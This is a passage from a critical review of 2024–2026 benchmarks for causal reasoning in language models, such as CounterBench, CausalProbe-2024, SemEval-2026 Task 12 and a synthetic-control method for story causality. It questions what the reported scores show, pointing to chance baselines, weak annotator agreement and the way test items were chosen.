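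Clarke and colleagues also tried the models on *CounterBench* (2025), a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and the random forest scored 79.1%. These scores could mean that the models' skill doesn't carry over to the new questions. But if the models had learned the forest's shortcuts, they should have beaten chance here too, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. Scores that barely change across three years of models might also come from the prompt, which demanded a one-word answer, or from the labels. Someone should rerun the test with a prompt that allows longer answers before anyone relies on the result.

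### Familiar and unfamiliar content

Current models do worse on other 2026 tests than on CLadder. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 60.9% of intervention and counterfactual tasks with medical content, but 44.7% of those with nonsense content. Knowledge of medicine probably helped, as the parrot argument predicts, although the two sets may differ in other ways. A model with only 3 billion parameters solved 39.2% of the nonsense tasks after training on similar ones.

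*METER* (2026) asks about causes, interventions and counterfactuals in the same passages. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered roughly 87% of the questions about causes, 65% about interventions and 55% about counterfactuals. Models that read causal claims better than they work out what a change would do would produce this pattern, but the counterfactual questions may simply be harder. Zhao and colleagues point out that *METER* mostly reorganises older benchmarks, so its texts are not new to the models.

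*CausalDS* (2026) tests AI data science agents on causal questions. The newest model with results is GPT-6, which had a pass rate of 96% in one set of results and 90% in another, compared with 81% and 69% for GPT-5.5.

The design of *CausalFlip* (2026) would make shortcuts much harder to use. Like Balanced COPA, it pairs questions that have opposite answers. Its paired questions are nearly identical in meaning and differ only in the causal structure behind them.

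### Questions about recent events

Chi and colleagues made CausalProbe-2024 from early-2024 news to test whether models can answer questions about events they haven't read about. They distinguish *level-1* causal reasoning, which retrieves known causal facts, from *level-2*, which can work out new ones. They argue that models only reach level 1, partly because models predict each word from the words before it, and word order is not the same as causal order.

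That argument is insufficient. A sentence can state the effect before the cause, but the model has the whole sentence by the time it answers, and people also hear sentences one word at a time.

The drop in scores from COPA to the news questions is weak evidence for level 1 as well. Each news question comes with a background passage, which raised scores considerably. A model can often find the cause in the passage without recalling or deducing anything. In one version of the test, one to four options can be right. Models rarely chose the exact set, but when missing a right option was allowed and choosing a wrong one was not, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%.

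The only published scores are for four models from 2024 or earlier. The test has also lost its main advantage, since the articles may be in the training data of any model trained after spring 2024, and the questions are online.

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a competition on real news from June 2016 to November 2025. A system gets an event, four possible causes and about 20 documents, some of them irrelevant, and has to pick every direct cause. In one question, the event is the circulation of videos of Shinzo Abe's assassination on social media. The right answer is that a man fired twice at Abe, and the wrong ones include the use of a handmade gun and the arrest of the suspect. An exact answer scores 1, an incomplete one 0.5, and an answer with any wrong choice 0. Judging by the training and development questions, picking one option at random would score about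 0.27.

In a pilot on 200 questions, GPT-4 scored 68.7% with full documents and 70.4% with summaries. The winning system scored 0.95, the next two 0.91 and 0.90, and GPT-4.1-mini with simple fine-tuning scored 0.88. So systems with good evidence retrieval can now do this task very well.

It is unclear how much high scores on this test reflect causal understanding. Three annotators labelled each pair of events as having no, a moderate or a strong causal relation, and their agreement was only 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha. A system that scores 0.95 on labels like these has probably learned some conventions of the dataset. The winners also used logical consistency between questions to correct their answers, which has little to do with causes. Language models were involved in building the test as well. GPT-4.1 extracted the events, and three models scored each pair before people checked it. Most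 people who followed the news could answer the question about Abe without the documents, but the pilot had no run without them to measure how many answers a model could give from memory.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

*Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to test directly whether one event caused another, instead of asking a model to judge. It uses the synthetic control method from economics. To estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, economists combined other Spanish regions into an artificial region that matched it before the violence began. GDP per person in the Basque Country then fell about 10 percentage points behind that of the artificial region.

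Wang and colleagues do the same with short stories. To find out whether one event caused the ending, their program works as follows:

1. Retrieve 100 similar stories from a large collection of simple children's stories.
2. Keep two to five that begin in much the same way but in which the supposed cause doesn't happen.
3. Convert the stories to vectors, and find the weighted mixture of their beginnings that comes closest to the original beginning.
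4. Mix their endings with the same weights, and turn the result back into text.
5. Ask GPT-3.5 whether the original ending occurs in that text. If it does, it would have happened anyway, so the event was not its cause.

One test used 70 stories, each with four events that might have caused the ending. The stories were chosen from a set of 340 because GPT-4 Turbo had wrongly named at least three causes in each of the 70.

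| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked for the causes | 0.205 | 0.846 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked whether the ending would still have happened | 0.157 | 0.901 | 0.267 |
| COLA, an earlier method that also compares alternatives | 0.244 | 0.864 | 0.380 |
| Synthetic control | 0.266 | 0.750 | 0.393 |
| Always answering "cause" | 0.232 | 1.000 | 0.377 |

The last row is calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's precision and recall, which imply that 65 of the 280 candidate events are gold causes. A program that accepts every event would therefore have an F1 of 0.377, and the new method scores less than two points higher. The choice of stories more or less guaranteed GPT-4 Turbo's low score, and nobody has published results for the other 270 stories or for a current model.

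The stories also show how hard it is to get labels that track causation. In one, Denise goes for a walk to play Pokémon Go, looks at her screen while crossing a street, is nearly hit by a car and decides to play only on the sidewalk from then on. The gold label names the near miss as the only cause of her decision. GPT-4 Turbo named all four earlier events, including her love of the game and the walk. Its answer is defensible by a counterfactual test, because if Denise hadn't gone for the walk, she wouldn't have been nearly hit or made the decision. The label records only the cause that a reader would think worth mentioning.
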